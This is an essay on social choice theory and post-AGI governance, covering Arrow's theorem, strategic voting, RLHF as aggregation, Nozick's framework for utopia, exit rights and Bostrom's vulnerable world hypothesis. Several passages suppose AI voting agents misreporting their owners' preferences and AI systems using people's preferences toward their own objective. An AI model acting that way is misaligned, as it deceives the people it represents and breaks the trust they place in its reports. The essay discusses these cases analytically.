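All three rankings make sense. The Cautious accept Share as a second choice because they could leave their own holdings untouched. The Sharers prefer Build to Wait because they want something within their lifetimes, which Build might give them and Wait would not. The Builders would rather wait than see the resources split up permanently.

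Wait beats Share by 65% to 35%, Share beats Build by 75% to 25%, and Build beats Wait by 60% to 40%. Whatever the world picks, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give great power to whoever chooses the order of the votes. If people vote first on Wait against Share, Wait wins that vote but then loses to Build. Starting with Share against Build leads to Wait, and starting with Build against Wait leads to Share.

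### Arrow's theorem

Other methods always produce a ranking. In the Borda count, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. For every hundred voters, Share gets 110 points, Wait 105 and Build 85. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking could meet five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out these conditions. The table lists each one with a method that breaks only that condition.

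| Condition | What it requires | A method that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works whatever people prefer | Majority voting, used only where no cycle can arise |
| Social ordering | The result is a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties | Majority voting |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society | A fixed ranking that ignores the voters |
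| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How society ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two | The Borda count |
| No dictator | There is nobody whose strict preferences society always follows | Copying one person's ranking |

Arrow proved that with three or more options, and at least two voters, no method meets all five.

The proof shows that a method meeting the first four conditions must have a dictator. Call a group decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever the whole group does, whatever everyone else thinks. By the Pareto principle, all the voters together are decisive. Split any decisive group in two, and suppose one half has the Cautious ranking, the other half has the Sharers' ranking, and everyone outside the group has the Builders' ranking. Both halves prefer Share to Build, so society does too. If society also ranks Wait above Build, the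 Cautious half has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers Wait to Build. If it doesn't, Share must rank above Wait, and the Sharers have prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers Share to Wait.

Either way, one half of the group has prevailed over everyone else on one pair of options, which is enough to make that half decisive on every pair. Suppose a group can get Wait ranked above Share even when everyone else prefers Share to Wait. Let its members rank Wait first, Share second and Build third, while everyone else puts Share first. Society ranks Wait above Share because of the group, and Share above Build because everybody does, so it must rank Wait above Build. This holds however the other voters rank Wait against Build, so by independence the group decides that pair as well. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. Repeated splitting produces smaller and smaller decisive groups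 until only one person is left.

The proof relies on the same three rankings that produce a cycle under majority voting. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) reviews recent work showing that every method that meets the Pareto principle and independence and has no dictator produces a cycle for some combination of preferences.

Slightly relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if ties need not be transitive, the other conditions lead to an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each veto a decision. A world constitution could give every person a veto, but then society could never rank one of the three policies above another, since each has opponents.

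### Overstatements of the theorem

None of Arrow's five conditions is about fairness, so some writers on AI draw too much from his result. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), a study of AI agents that negotiate with each other, infers from it that no debate protocol can guarantee a collectively fair outcome. But independence makes fairness harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. To check this, society must know how each of them feels about swapping baskets, but independence forbids using that information to compare the present division with another. A method that takes envy into account therefore violates independence, and is arguably fairer for doing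 so.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) call fairly aligning a single AI system with several parties "impossible as such", a conclusion they defend in a separate paper. Arrow's and Sen's theorems are too weak to support that conclusion, because they don't establish how often a method fails or how much harm its failures do.

The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. He is right that no policy in the solar system example is the will of the majority, but people can still agree on a procedure and accept its result. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann (2026) objects in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Moving the problem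 there is still progress, because people who disagree about how to live often agree about how to take turns, count votes or choose a judge.

### Dishonest votes and the agents that cast them

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but voters can lie. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately, in 1973 and 1975, that a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. This is true of any method that has no dictator, picks a single winner from three or more options, lets each of them win in some case, leaves nothing to chance and works for all rankings.

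In the Borda count above, Share wins with 110 points to Wait's 105. If ten of the forty Cautious voters pretend to prefer Build to Share, Share drops to 100 and Build rises to 95, so Wait wins. If thirty do, Build wins with 115, their least preferred result. Today this risk discourages people from trying, since few know how others will vote and hardly anyone can get the right number of voters to misstate their preferences.

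AI agents that vote on people's behalf could do both. An agent told to get the best result for its owner will misreport the owner's wishes whenever that helps, and the Builders' agents will do the same. The outcome could then depend on whose agents predict best. When critics objected that people could vote strategically, Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied that his method was for honest people. Medieval supporters of the same method recommended oaths. A society could instead require voting agents to report truthfully and have inspectors check their software, although owners could still lie to their own agents.

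People may also have reason to keep their preferences to themselves. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies to AI the principle that telling a system one's preferences should never lead to a worse result than staying silent. An AI system could easily violate this principle if it used those preferences to pursue its own objective.

### Comparing how much people care

Rankings omit how strongly people feel, but scores can include it. Suppose the Cautious score Wait 10, Share 8 and Build 0, the Sharers score Share 10, Build 3 and Wait 0, and the Builders score Build 10, Wait 4 and Share 0. The averages are 6.7 for Share, 5.0 for Wait and about 3.6 for Build, so Share wins and the cycle no longer prevents a decision. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave this approach a foundation by proving that if individuals and society all choose consistently under risk, and society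 is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the Builders' feelings are ten times as intense as everyone else's, Build wins easily. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, and Sen proved in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers things doesn't help unless people's scales are comparable. But a rough comparison may be enough, since Share stays ahead in the example unless the Builders' feelings count more than about two and a quarter times as much as other people's. The greater difficulty in practice is that everyone gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

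A less demanding method is for voters to grade each policy as excellent, acceptable or terrible, and for society to rank policies by their median grade. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are adapted to grades, a possibility Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview. However, it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by grades such as "acceptable".

### Limited disagreement, lotteries and near misses

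Cycles can't arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point. If people disagreed only about how fast to expand into space, the favourite speed of the voter in the middle would beat every other speed, and nobody could gain by lying about their favourite. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's cycle doesn't fit this pattern. In the solar system example, each policy is some group's worst option, so whichever policy goes in the middle of the line, one group ranks it last.

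There is evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to such a line, and AI mediators might help. But policies for a world after AGI differ in speed, ownership and risk at once, so relying on a single line would be unwise.

Another way to decide is by lottery. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe maximal lotteries, which give each option a probability such that no other option or lottery has majority support against them on average. In the example, the probabilities are 50% for Wait, 20% for Share and 30% for Build. Against Wait, the lottery loses by 30 points when it picks Share and wins by 20 when it picks Build, and these cancel out because 0.2 × 30 equals 0.3 × 20. When one option beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery always picks it, so even a minority of 49% may never get its favourite.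 In a cycle like this one, a lottery suits a chatbot that answers the same question millions of times, because each of the competing answers appears regularly. It suits a constitution for the solar system less well, because there is only one draw and the losers may have to live with the result permanently.

Voting methods can also meet Arrow's conditions approximately. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) scores methods between 0 and 1 instead of passing or failing them. The score for independence is based on how much the ranking of the other candidates changes when each candidate is removed in turn. The score for the Pareto principle is based on the pair of candidates on which the fewest voters agree with the result. This score is 0 if the result reverses a unanimous preference and 1 if the result follows the majority on every pair.

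The Borda count does badly on the solar system example. Removing Build reverses the order of Share and Wait, and removing Share reverses the order of Wait and Build, so its independence score is only one third. Its Pareto score is 0.54. But in 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda count scored highest on both measures among the five methods that Sana and colleagues compared. Arrow's theorem still holds in this setting, so a method with a perfect independence score and a Pareto score above 0 in every possible case has a dictator. The Scottish results show only that a method can score much higher in ordinary elections than in the worst case, and a vote on the future of the solar system might not be like an ordinary election.

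### Collective choice inside AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Mishra examined, already combines conflicting preferences. Developers fit a reward model, which scores answers, to people's comparisons of answers. According to Halpern and colleagues, if the comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give any answer any score, the standard procedure ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. This ranking favours answers that few people mind over answers with both keen supporters and keen opponents.

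Like the Borda count, it is also sensitive to near copies. Suppose someone adds a reworded version of Wait, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. With four options, each person's first choice gets 3 points. Wait wins with 205 points, while Share and Build score 145 each and the copy scores 105. Without the copy, Share would have won. This matters because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many similar answers, but somebody must decide which answers count as similar.

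Practical reward models use the same parameters to score different answers, so a fitted model may rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer an answer. If each person makes only one comparison, the data can look the same whether people are indifferent between two answers or evenly split with strong preferences. Under some assumptions, a second comparison from each person is enough to distinguish these cases. Both faults come from particular methods, which developers can replace.

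### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should rely on this prediction rather than on their present preferences. For example, someone who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond really wants box B if the diamond is in box B.

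This could remove some cycles. If the Builders learned that owners of small holdings would willingly pool them for large projects, they might rank Share above Wait, and Share would then beat both other policies. Better information could also deepen disagreement, but the proposal doesn't require everyone's wishes to converge. The AI acts only on wishes that cohere, meaning many people would hold them strongly and clearly and few would strongly oppose them. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity may outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%. The proposal avoids Arrow's theorem by comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences.

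Where people's wishes lack coherence, the AI leaves options open, and if their wishes are too hard to predict, it stops instead of guessing. Yudkowsky wants the whole attempt to fail "visibly and safely" if humanity's wishes are too chaotic. This is prudent but not neutral, because in the solar system example, leaving options open means leaving the resources alone, which is the Wait policy. The Sharers like that policy least, and 60% of voters prefer Build to Wait. The best defence of Wait is that it can be reversed later, although that doesn't help people who die before then.

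The programmers must also choose the starting rules. Yudkowsky admits that a selfish 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights, because he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome, with the power to stop the process but not to steer it. So a few people would still decide how to combine everyone's wishes and whether to go ahead.

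### Values without a common measure

Berlin's doubt applies even when only one person is choosing. He held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure, which is a stronger claim than that they are hard to compare. Suppose someone cannot say whether a freer society or a more equal one is better. If the two were equally good, adding one public holiday to the freer society would make it the better choice, but usually the person still seems unable to rank them.

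*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) concludes that no consistent utility function can fully represent human values. An AI could keep a list of options that no other option beats in every respect, but it must still pick one when it acts. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human each time, which is too slow for most purposes.

The reply is that choosing doesn't require a common measure. Parliaments divide money between courts and hospitals without a unit for both justice and health. Their budgets imply some rate of exchange, but nobody has to believe it is the only correct one. Similarly, an AI could consistently follow one of several reasonable rankings even if none is uniquely right. Someone still has to decide who picks the ranking and whether people can change it. Spizzirri also thinks the real danger begins when a system's values stop responding to correction.

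### Letting different people have different answers

When people disagree, the most effective solution is often to avoid making a collective decision. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to preserve disagreement in what AI systems do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes systems that present the range of views people hold, systems that follow whichever view a user specifies, and systems that give each answer as often as people do. A model can match opinion on average and still seriously misrepresent particular groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour a proposal, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall average of 50%.

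People who disagree about religion or diet can each get different advice, and separate communities could have different laws. But people must decide together what happens to the solar system, because the Builders' single world programme and the Sharers' private holdings need the same asteroids. They must also decide together which questions to leave to individuals. Yudkowsky would start with a collective decision on this, because a collective process can later give power to individuals, whereas a system that gives every individual a permanent veto may never be able to take it back. But if the first collective decision goes badly, the majority may never give individuals that power.

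## Self-governing communities and the right to leave

People who keep losing votes could join a community of people who share their views. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick describes how a world of many such communities would run, which he calls a framework for utopia. Any group may found a community and run it by rules its members accept. A monastery can ban novels, and a commune can require its members to share their income equally. Communities choose whom to admit. A central authority stops communities from invading each other, settles their disputes and enforces the right to leave, but it doesn't tell anyone how to live.

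Nozick argues that no single society would suit everyone. He lists dozens of people, including Buddha, Frank Sinatra and Emma Goldman, and invites the reader to describe the society that would be best for all of them. He argues that even readers who still believe in a single best society should want many communities to try different arrangements and people to abandon the ones that fail, because nobody could design the best society without trying it out.

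### How communities compete for members

Nozick also argues that communities would have to treat their members well. In his thought experiment, everyone can create a world by imagining it, and the inhabitants may leave for worlds they imagine themselves. He calls a world with this freedom an association. An association is stable if no member can imagine another stable association they would rather join. A tyrant can't create a stable association, because his subjects would do better in the same world without him. More generally, an association is unstable if any group of its members would do better by leaving together.

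In a stable association, each member receives roughly what they add to it, which economists call their marginal contribution. Suppose Ines is a teacher, and each of several communities would gain 50 units of goods a year from her lessons. None will give her more than 50, because it would lose by admitting her. If one offers 30, another can gain by offering 40, and the bidding continues until she gets about 50. The exceptions are gifts and communities where everyone accepts another rule, such as equal shares.

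Nozick calls this argument intuitive and doesn't prove that stable associations exist. He describes a case with no stable associations, in which a community's total income is the square of its membership. Ten people have 100 units, or 10 each, while twenty have 400, or 20 each. Everyone keeps leaving for a larger community, so no community of any fixed size is stable.

### Members whose work AI can do

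Now suppose an AI tutor can give the same lessons for 2 units a year. A community that admits Ines saves only those 2 units, so competition raises her pay only to 2. If her food and housing cost 10, no community gains by admitting her as a teacher, so she has nowhere to go even though she is allowed to leave where she lives.

The threat to leave also loses its force. The tyrant's subjects could do better without him because they did the work. If he owns the land and the machines, they would be poorer without him, and he wouldn't need their work. He would then have less reason to stop them from leaving or to treat them well. In the thought experiment, they could imagine a world where they had their own land and machines, but in reality nobody can get these by imagining them.

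Nozick would still say that Ines stays voluntarily. In his view, a lack of good options makes a choice involuntary only if other people limited those options by doing things they had no right to do. He applies this even to a worker who must take a job or starve. But this definition can't support the claim that communities will treat members well because members can leave, since that claim depends on members having somewhere better to go.

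Part of the argument can still hold. Ines may offer something that AI can't, such as friendship or a human voice in a choir. Whether a community gains by admitting her depends on how much her food and housing cost. If AI reduces that cost from 10 units to 0.5, a community that values her company at 1 unit now gains. Land may stay expensive, though, because AI can't make more of it in the places where people most want to live.

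Ines could also bring property. If she owns a share of AI-run industry that pays 20 units a year, she can pay her own living costs in any community. Her bargaining power then depends on how property was divided at the start and whether she has since sold her share. Nozick's central authority couldn't give her a new share, because it may not force one community to support people in another.

Generous communities could take her in, but generosity is hard to combine with free exit. Suppose a hundred people share 2,000 units equally, so that each gets 20, and then admit a hundred newcomers who own nothing. Everyone now gets 10. If the original members may take 20 units each when they leave, the less generous ones will go. Once fifty have left, everyone else gets about 6.7. If members must leave their property behind, leaving becomes expensive. Nozick asks what departing members may take with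 them but leaves the question open.

So competition doesn't guarantee a good deal to people who can offer only work that AI does more cheaply. The case for having many communities doesn't depend on that guarantee, but the right to leave then needs to be supported by an income that people keep when they move and at least one decent place that must admit them. Nozick's minimal state would provide neither. Bader argues that a larger state might come closer to Nozick's own ideal by making it easier to move.

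### Group autonomy and individual freedom

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defended a similar scheme in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as a sea of islands, each with its own authority, whose inhabitants tolerate the other islands. The basic freedom is freedom of association, which includes the freedom to leave. Kukathas doesn't require communities to be liberal internally or to educate children for independence. He accepts that some will treat their members badly, because he has even less trust in a central power with the job of correcting them. In his view, people are free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving.

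In 2002, the philosopher Susan Moller Okin had already objected to his earlier essays. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn from childhood that their place is at home. Women in these communities often have the most reason to leave but are the least able to. They also have less influence if they stay, since the leaders needn't fear losing them. And many don't want to give up their family and religion, so they need better treatment inside the community more than a way out. Okin seems right that if the right to leave justifies a community's power over its members, those members must be able to use that right.

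Nozick saw part of this problem. He says that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but that their parents may not want them to hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He also wonders what happens when someone wants to leave a community that paid for their education in return for a promise to work there. Bader finds a conflict here in Nozick's book. Under its theory of rights, a community may hold members to a contract to stay, but its account of utopia implies that a community has failed anyone who would rather be elsewhere.

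AI could make leaving a community much easier. A girl with a private AI assistant could learn a trade, compare communities and arrange a place to stay without asking her father. But the community could supply the only assistant she talks to and instruct it never to mention the outside world. Ramsahoye imagines AI systems that screen every piece of information crossing a border. AI's effect on the right to leave therefore depends largely on who controls people's assistants.

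Even a perfect right to leave is useless to a mind that someone has designed never to want to leave. Nozick noticed that such minds would ruin his thought experiment, because anyone could imagine a world of contented slaves. He therefore forbids people to imagine a world in a way that they know will make its inhabitants want to stay, but his real-world framework has no equivalent rule. Bader points out that a community could become stable by brainwashing or killing everyone who is dissatisfied. Ramsahoye adds that states might one day manufacture members with the desired values from the start.

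A ban on all shaping of minds would also forbid bringing up children, so a society needs a way to tell acceptable shaping from unacceptable shaping. C. S. Lewis proposed one in *The Abolition of Man*, which Joe Carlsmith discusses in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Lewis compares good teachers to grown birds that teach young birds to fly, and bad teachers to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. In his view, good teachers pass on standards they also apply to themselves. Carlsmith finds the book often sloppy, but takes seriously Lewis's worry that one generation could decide the values of all later ones.

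Lewis's distinction would excuse a sincere zealot who designs children to be incapable of doubting his own faith. A better test may be whether a mind that learned about other ways of life could come to prefer one of them. The framework could prohibit anyone from creating minds, human or digital, that fail this test. This would take a power away from communities, but without such a rule the right to leave would not protect people who were designed to stay.

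### The authority nobody can leave

If everyone is always to have an enforceable right to leave their community, no community can have the right to leave the framework that enforces it. Suppose a community called Stonegate forbids its members to leave. Their right to leave is enforceable only if an outside authority can overrule Stonegate's leaders, and they would lose that protection if Stonegate withdrew from the authority. Even a unanimous withdrawal would be a problem, because some members may later change their minds, and children born afterwards never agreed to it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls such an authority a "non-exitable enforcement layer" and considers the need for one probably not fatal, since liberal states already fill this role.

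This is a contradiction only if people demand to have no master at all. They can still divide and limit the master's power. For example, several states could agree by treaty to protect anyone who flees from one of the others, with no world government above them. This arrangement could prove unstable, because the states may later find it more convenient to return each other's runaways. How likely that is depends on their interests. A single authority wouldn't need such a treaty, but if it is strong enough to make any community let people leave, it can also stop them from leaving. Nozick sets aside the question of how to control it, saying that he has nothing special to add to what others have written about checks and balances.

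The framework isn't neutral either. Nozick wants it to stay voluntary permanently, although he expects its details to change. Bader explains that it can satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but not everyone's preferences about the framework itself. Someone who wants a world without novels can live in a community without them, but must put up with a framework that lets others read them. Nozick's framework gives no weight to preferences about other people's communities, much as one reply to Sen's theorem gives no weight to meddlesome preferences about how other people live.

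It is also unclear how much the authority may do to protect people. If a community teaches its children only scripture, some outsiders will want to rescue the children, while others will see that as an attack on the community's religion. Ramsahoye wants a democratic world federation that could intervene, without violence, against regimes that trap their members. But the federation would need inspectors, courts and a definition of trapping, so it could end up deciding much of how communities live. A narrower duty to give every adult a private chance to leave would require less interference, but it would do little for young children.

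### Tolerating the intolerant

Nozick's framework is acceptable to people who want their own kind of community to exist without needing everyone to join it, and to missionaries who hope to persuade everyone else. It is not acceptable to those he calls imperialistic utopians, who want to force everyone into one way of life. They may live that way in their own community, but the central authority has to stop them from conquering others, and it is hard to decide how early it may act.

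In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that unlimited tolerance destroys itself, because the intolerant will eventually destroy the tolerant. People often quote this to justify banning intolerant opinions, but Popper thought a ban unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He still claimed a right to use force if necessary, because intolerant movements may refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with violence.

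Rawls drew a similar line in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that an intolerant sect has no ground for complaint if others deny it a freedom that it would deny them. But they may restrict its freedom only when they have good reason to believe that their own security or the institutions of liberty are in danger. Rawls hoped that living under free institutions would gradually make such a sect more tolerant, unless it was very strong at the start or grew very fast.

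After AGI, a sect might grow very fast, for example by copying digital members or building weapons in automated factories. Others might then have to act on weaker evidence than Rawls wanted, or agree in advance on limits that apply to every community. AI could also blur the difference between argument and force. Ramsahoye describes AI propaganda tailored to each person's psychological weaknesses. He concludes that if such methods develop faster than defences, expansionist cultures will have to be excluded from the common order or even eliminated.

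That goes much further than Popper or Rawls, because it could condemn a culture merely for being persuasive. A ban on particular methods, such as deceiving people about who is speaking or interfering directly with their brains, would restrain aggressive cultures but still let honest missionaries try to convert the whole world.

### Free choice and diversity

If the missionaries succeed, or if everyone moves to the same place, diversity ends without anyone using force. Nozick's argument about wealth applies here. Suppose society distributes wealth in whatever way the reader considers fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Everyone acted freely, but the original distribution is gone. Nozick concludes that liberty upsets a pattern such as equal shares unless someone continually stops people from transferring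 their property or takes some of it back afterwards.

Diversity is also a pattern if the goal is, for instance, that ten cultures always have at least 2,000 members each. Suppose they start with 10,000 each and births balance deaths. Every year, 2% of the members of each less popular culture move to the most popular one. After a century, it has about 88,000 members and the others have about 1,300 each. Preserving the pattern by force would have required stopping people from moving.

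In the basketball case, Nozick stresses that people who didn't buy a ticket still have everything they had before. But when people leave a small culture, those who stay may no longer have enough speakers for their language or enough players for their orchestra. Nozick would answer that those who stay have no right to other people's cooperation. According to the EA Forum survey, a liberal pluralist would object to a single culture only if some pressure, such as competition, had effectively forced people into it. This position gives up the strong version of pluralism.

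Yet free movement doesn't always end in one culture. Nozick admits that some weak patterns may survive free choice, and says someone should investigate whether an unplanned process could restore a pattern after people depart from it. Migration in both directions would be such a process. Suppose fifty people a year also move from the largest culture to each of the small ones. The small cultures then shrink towards 2,500 members and stop there, because the 2% who leave each year are then replaced by the fifty who arrive. All ten cultures survive without restrictions on movement.

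AI could help small cultures in other ways. People with rare tastes could find each other more easily, and a village of three hundred could have an excellent hospital if machines ran it. But AI could also make the most popular culture more attractive. So whether free choice conflicts with lasting diversity is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on whether competition favours some value systems over others.

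### Walls between cultures

In *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson divides the design of a utopia into three problems. The garden is the rich inner life of a community, the world is the larger order around it, and the wall is the way it deals with outsiders. He imagines a human quarter in a city of aliens. The quarter is too small to supply all its own needs, so the humans must trade with aliens they don't understand or trust. The wall is therefore a set of simple rules for dealing with strangers, such as paying experts only for results. Communities with very different inner lives could use similar rules.

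Ramsahoye turns Hanson's image into a grid. One axis measures cultural integrity, meaning how well communities preserve their way of life and pass it on. The other measures how easily people and ideas can cross borders.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| High cultural integrity | Enclosure: cultures survive, but their members can't leave | Meta-utopia: distinct cultures survive, and people and ideas move between them |
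| Low cultural integrity | Collapse: cultures lose their identity, and nothing from outside revives them | Takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

Ramsahoye thinks a takeover could happen because one set of ideas spreads best, because one state wins the race for AI and imposes its culture, or because everyone adopts the same utopia. In a subsection, Aaron Aggarwal argues that protection against takeover can cause enclosure. A community that closes its borders and filters information to preserve its culture also traps its members and keeps them from learning about alternatives. Reopening the borders exposes the culture to takeover. Aggarwal concludes that a good outcome requires selective defences, and considers it an open empirical question whether they are achievable.

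Ramsahoye calls the four outcomes attractor states, meaning that civilisations tend to move towards them, but offers no model or data to show that they do. If open borders weaken cultural integrity, as Aggarwal's argument suggests, there may be no stable way to have both, and the grid can't show whether there is. The grid also gives a whole civilisation a single integrity score, so it rates a takeover as "low" even though the winning culture passes itself on extremely well and only the others fail to.

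To protect its culture, a community might refuse visitors, ban foreign films and block outside advertising, as long as every adult could speak privately with outsiders and leave with enough to live on. These rules would keep out much unwanted influence without trapping anyone, but they couldn't save a culture whose members preferred to live elsewhere.

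## Open access to powerful technology, privacy and safety from catastrophe

However strange its rules, a community that leaves its neighbours alone endangers them only if one of its members can build something that kills people far beyond its borders. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

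Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't know that a bomb would require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If bombs had been easy to make, Bostrom thinks secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have had the same idea. He expects that attackers would then have destroyed many cities.

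Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for more than a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

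### The premises

Some of the dangers Bostrom describes come from states. When they come from individuals or small groups, his argument implies that wide access to powerful technology, freedom from intrusive monitoring and safety from catastrophe can't all last. This conclusion needs five premises:

1. Some technology lets a small group cause mass destruction.
2. Wide access puts that technology within reach of very many people.
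3. A few of those people would use it, whatever the punishment. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
4. Nobody can protect the victims at a reasonable cost.
5. Only intrusive monitoring can reliably reveal the attackers in time.

If all five premises are true, a society that wants safety must restrict the technology or watch the people who have it. A lucky society could still keep all three goals for a long time, so they don't logically contradict each other. The conflict depends on facts about technology and people, and it disappears if any premise is false.

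A large population will almost certainly include a few people willing to attack out of hatred, revenge, delusion or mere curiosity. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, for example, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Making people kinder would help less than one might expect. Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed to cause devastation is somewhere from 1 to 10,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would then prevent devastation only if more than 5,000 were needed, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom estimates a reduction in risk of 5% or 10%.

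### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose a million people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is then about 0.1%. The chance of going 1,000 years without a catastrophe is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

| People with access | Yearly chance for each person | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
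|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | Practically zero |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 63% | Practically zero |

When the hazard is small, it roughly equals the number of people with access times each person's chance, so giving ten times as many people access cancels a tenfold reduction in each person's chance. One in a billion may also be optimistic. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If exactly one in a million does, a one-in-a-billion chance per person means that a willing attacker has a 0.1% chance of succeeding each year. If the attacker's chance were 10%, a society with a million people with access would have a 37% chance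 of lasting ten years.

The table assumes that the hazard is known and constant. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the dangerous technology is impossible, and that the hazard is 0.2% a year if it is possible. The average hazard now is still 0.1%, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years rises to 57%. People would also take precautions after a near miss. The table is therefore not a forecast, but it shows why a risk too small to notice in any one person can be unacceptable when many people pose it.

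AI could raise the risk by teaching novices difficult skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading AI models of the time, with no safety filters.

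Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to reveal a moderate effect, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

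This is reassuring about novices who used the models of mid-2025. But if AI multiplied each person's chance of causing a catastrophe by 1.42, the chance that a population of a million lasts 1,000 years would fall from 37% to 24%. AI has also improved greatly since the trial, and it didn't include trained biologists, who have the practical skills the novices lacked.

### Making protection cheap

The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to attack or destroy with those needed to protect. If protection takes few enough resources, the three-way conflict disappears, because people can have both powerful technology and privacy without being able to do much harm. Suppose each person infected with a new disease would infect three others. If vaccines and air filters prevent 70% of these infections, each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, and outbreaks die out. An air filter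 works no matter who released the disease, so it doesn't require watching people. In the example of a million people, protection that stops 999 of every 1,000 attacks raises the chance of lasting 1,000 years from 37% to 99.9%.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a political programme on this idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect without giving anyone power over others, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and secure software. He argues that a world where defence is easy is also better for freedom, because people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful ruler. One of his examples is Switzerland, where mountains have helped people defend themselves.

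Bostrom had earlier proposed a related principle, differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. Inventors often reply that if they don't build something dangerous, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that a scientist's work would be a waste of time if it didn't make discoveries arrive sooner. Even a month's delay may matter if every month without a defence is dangerous.

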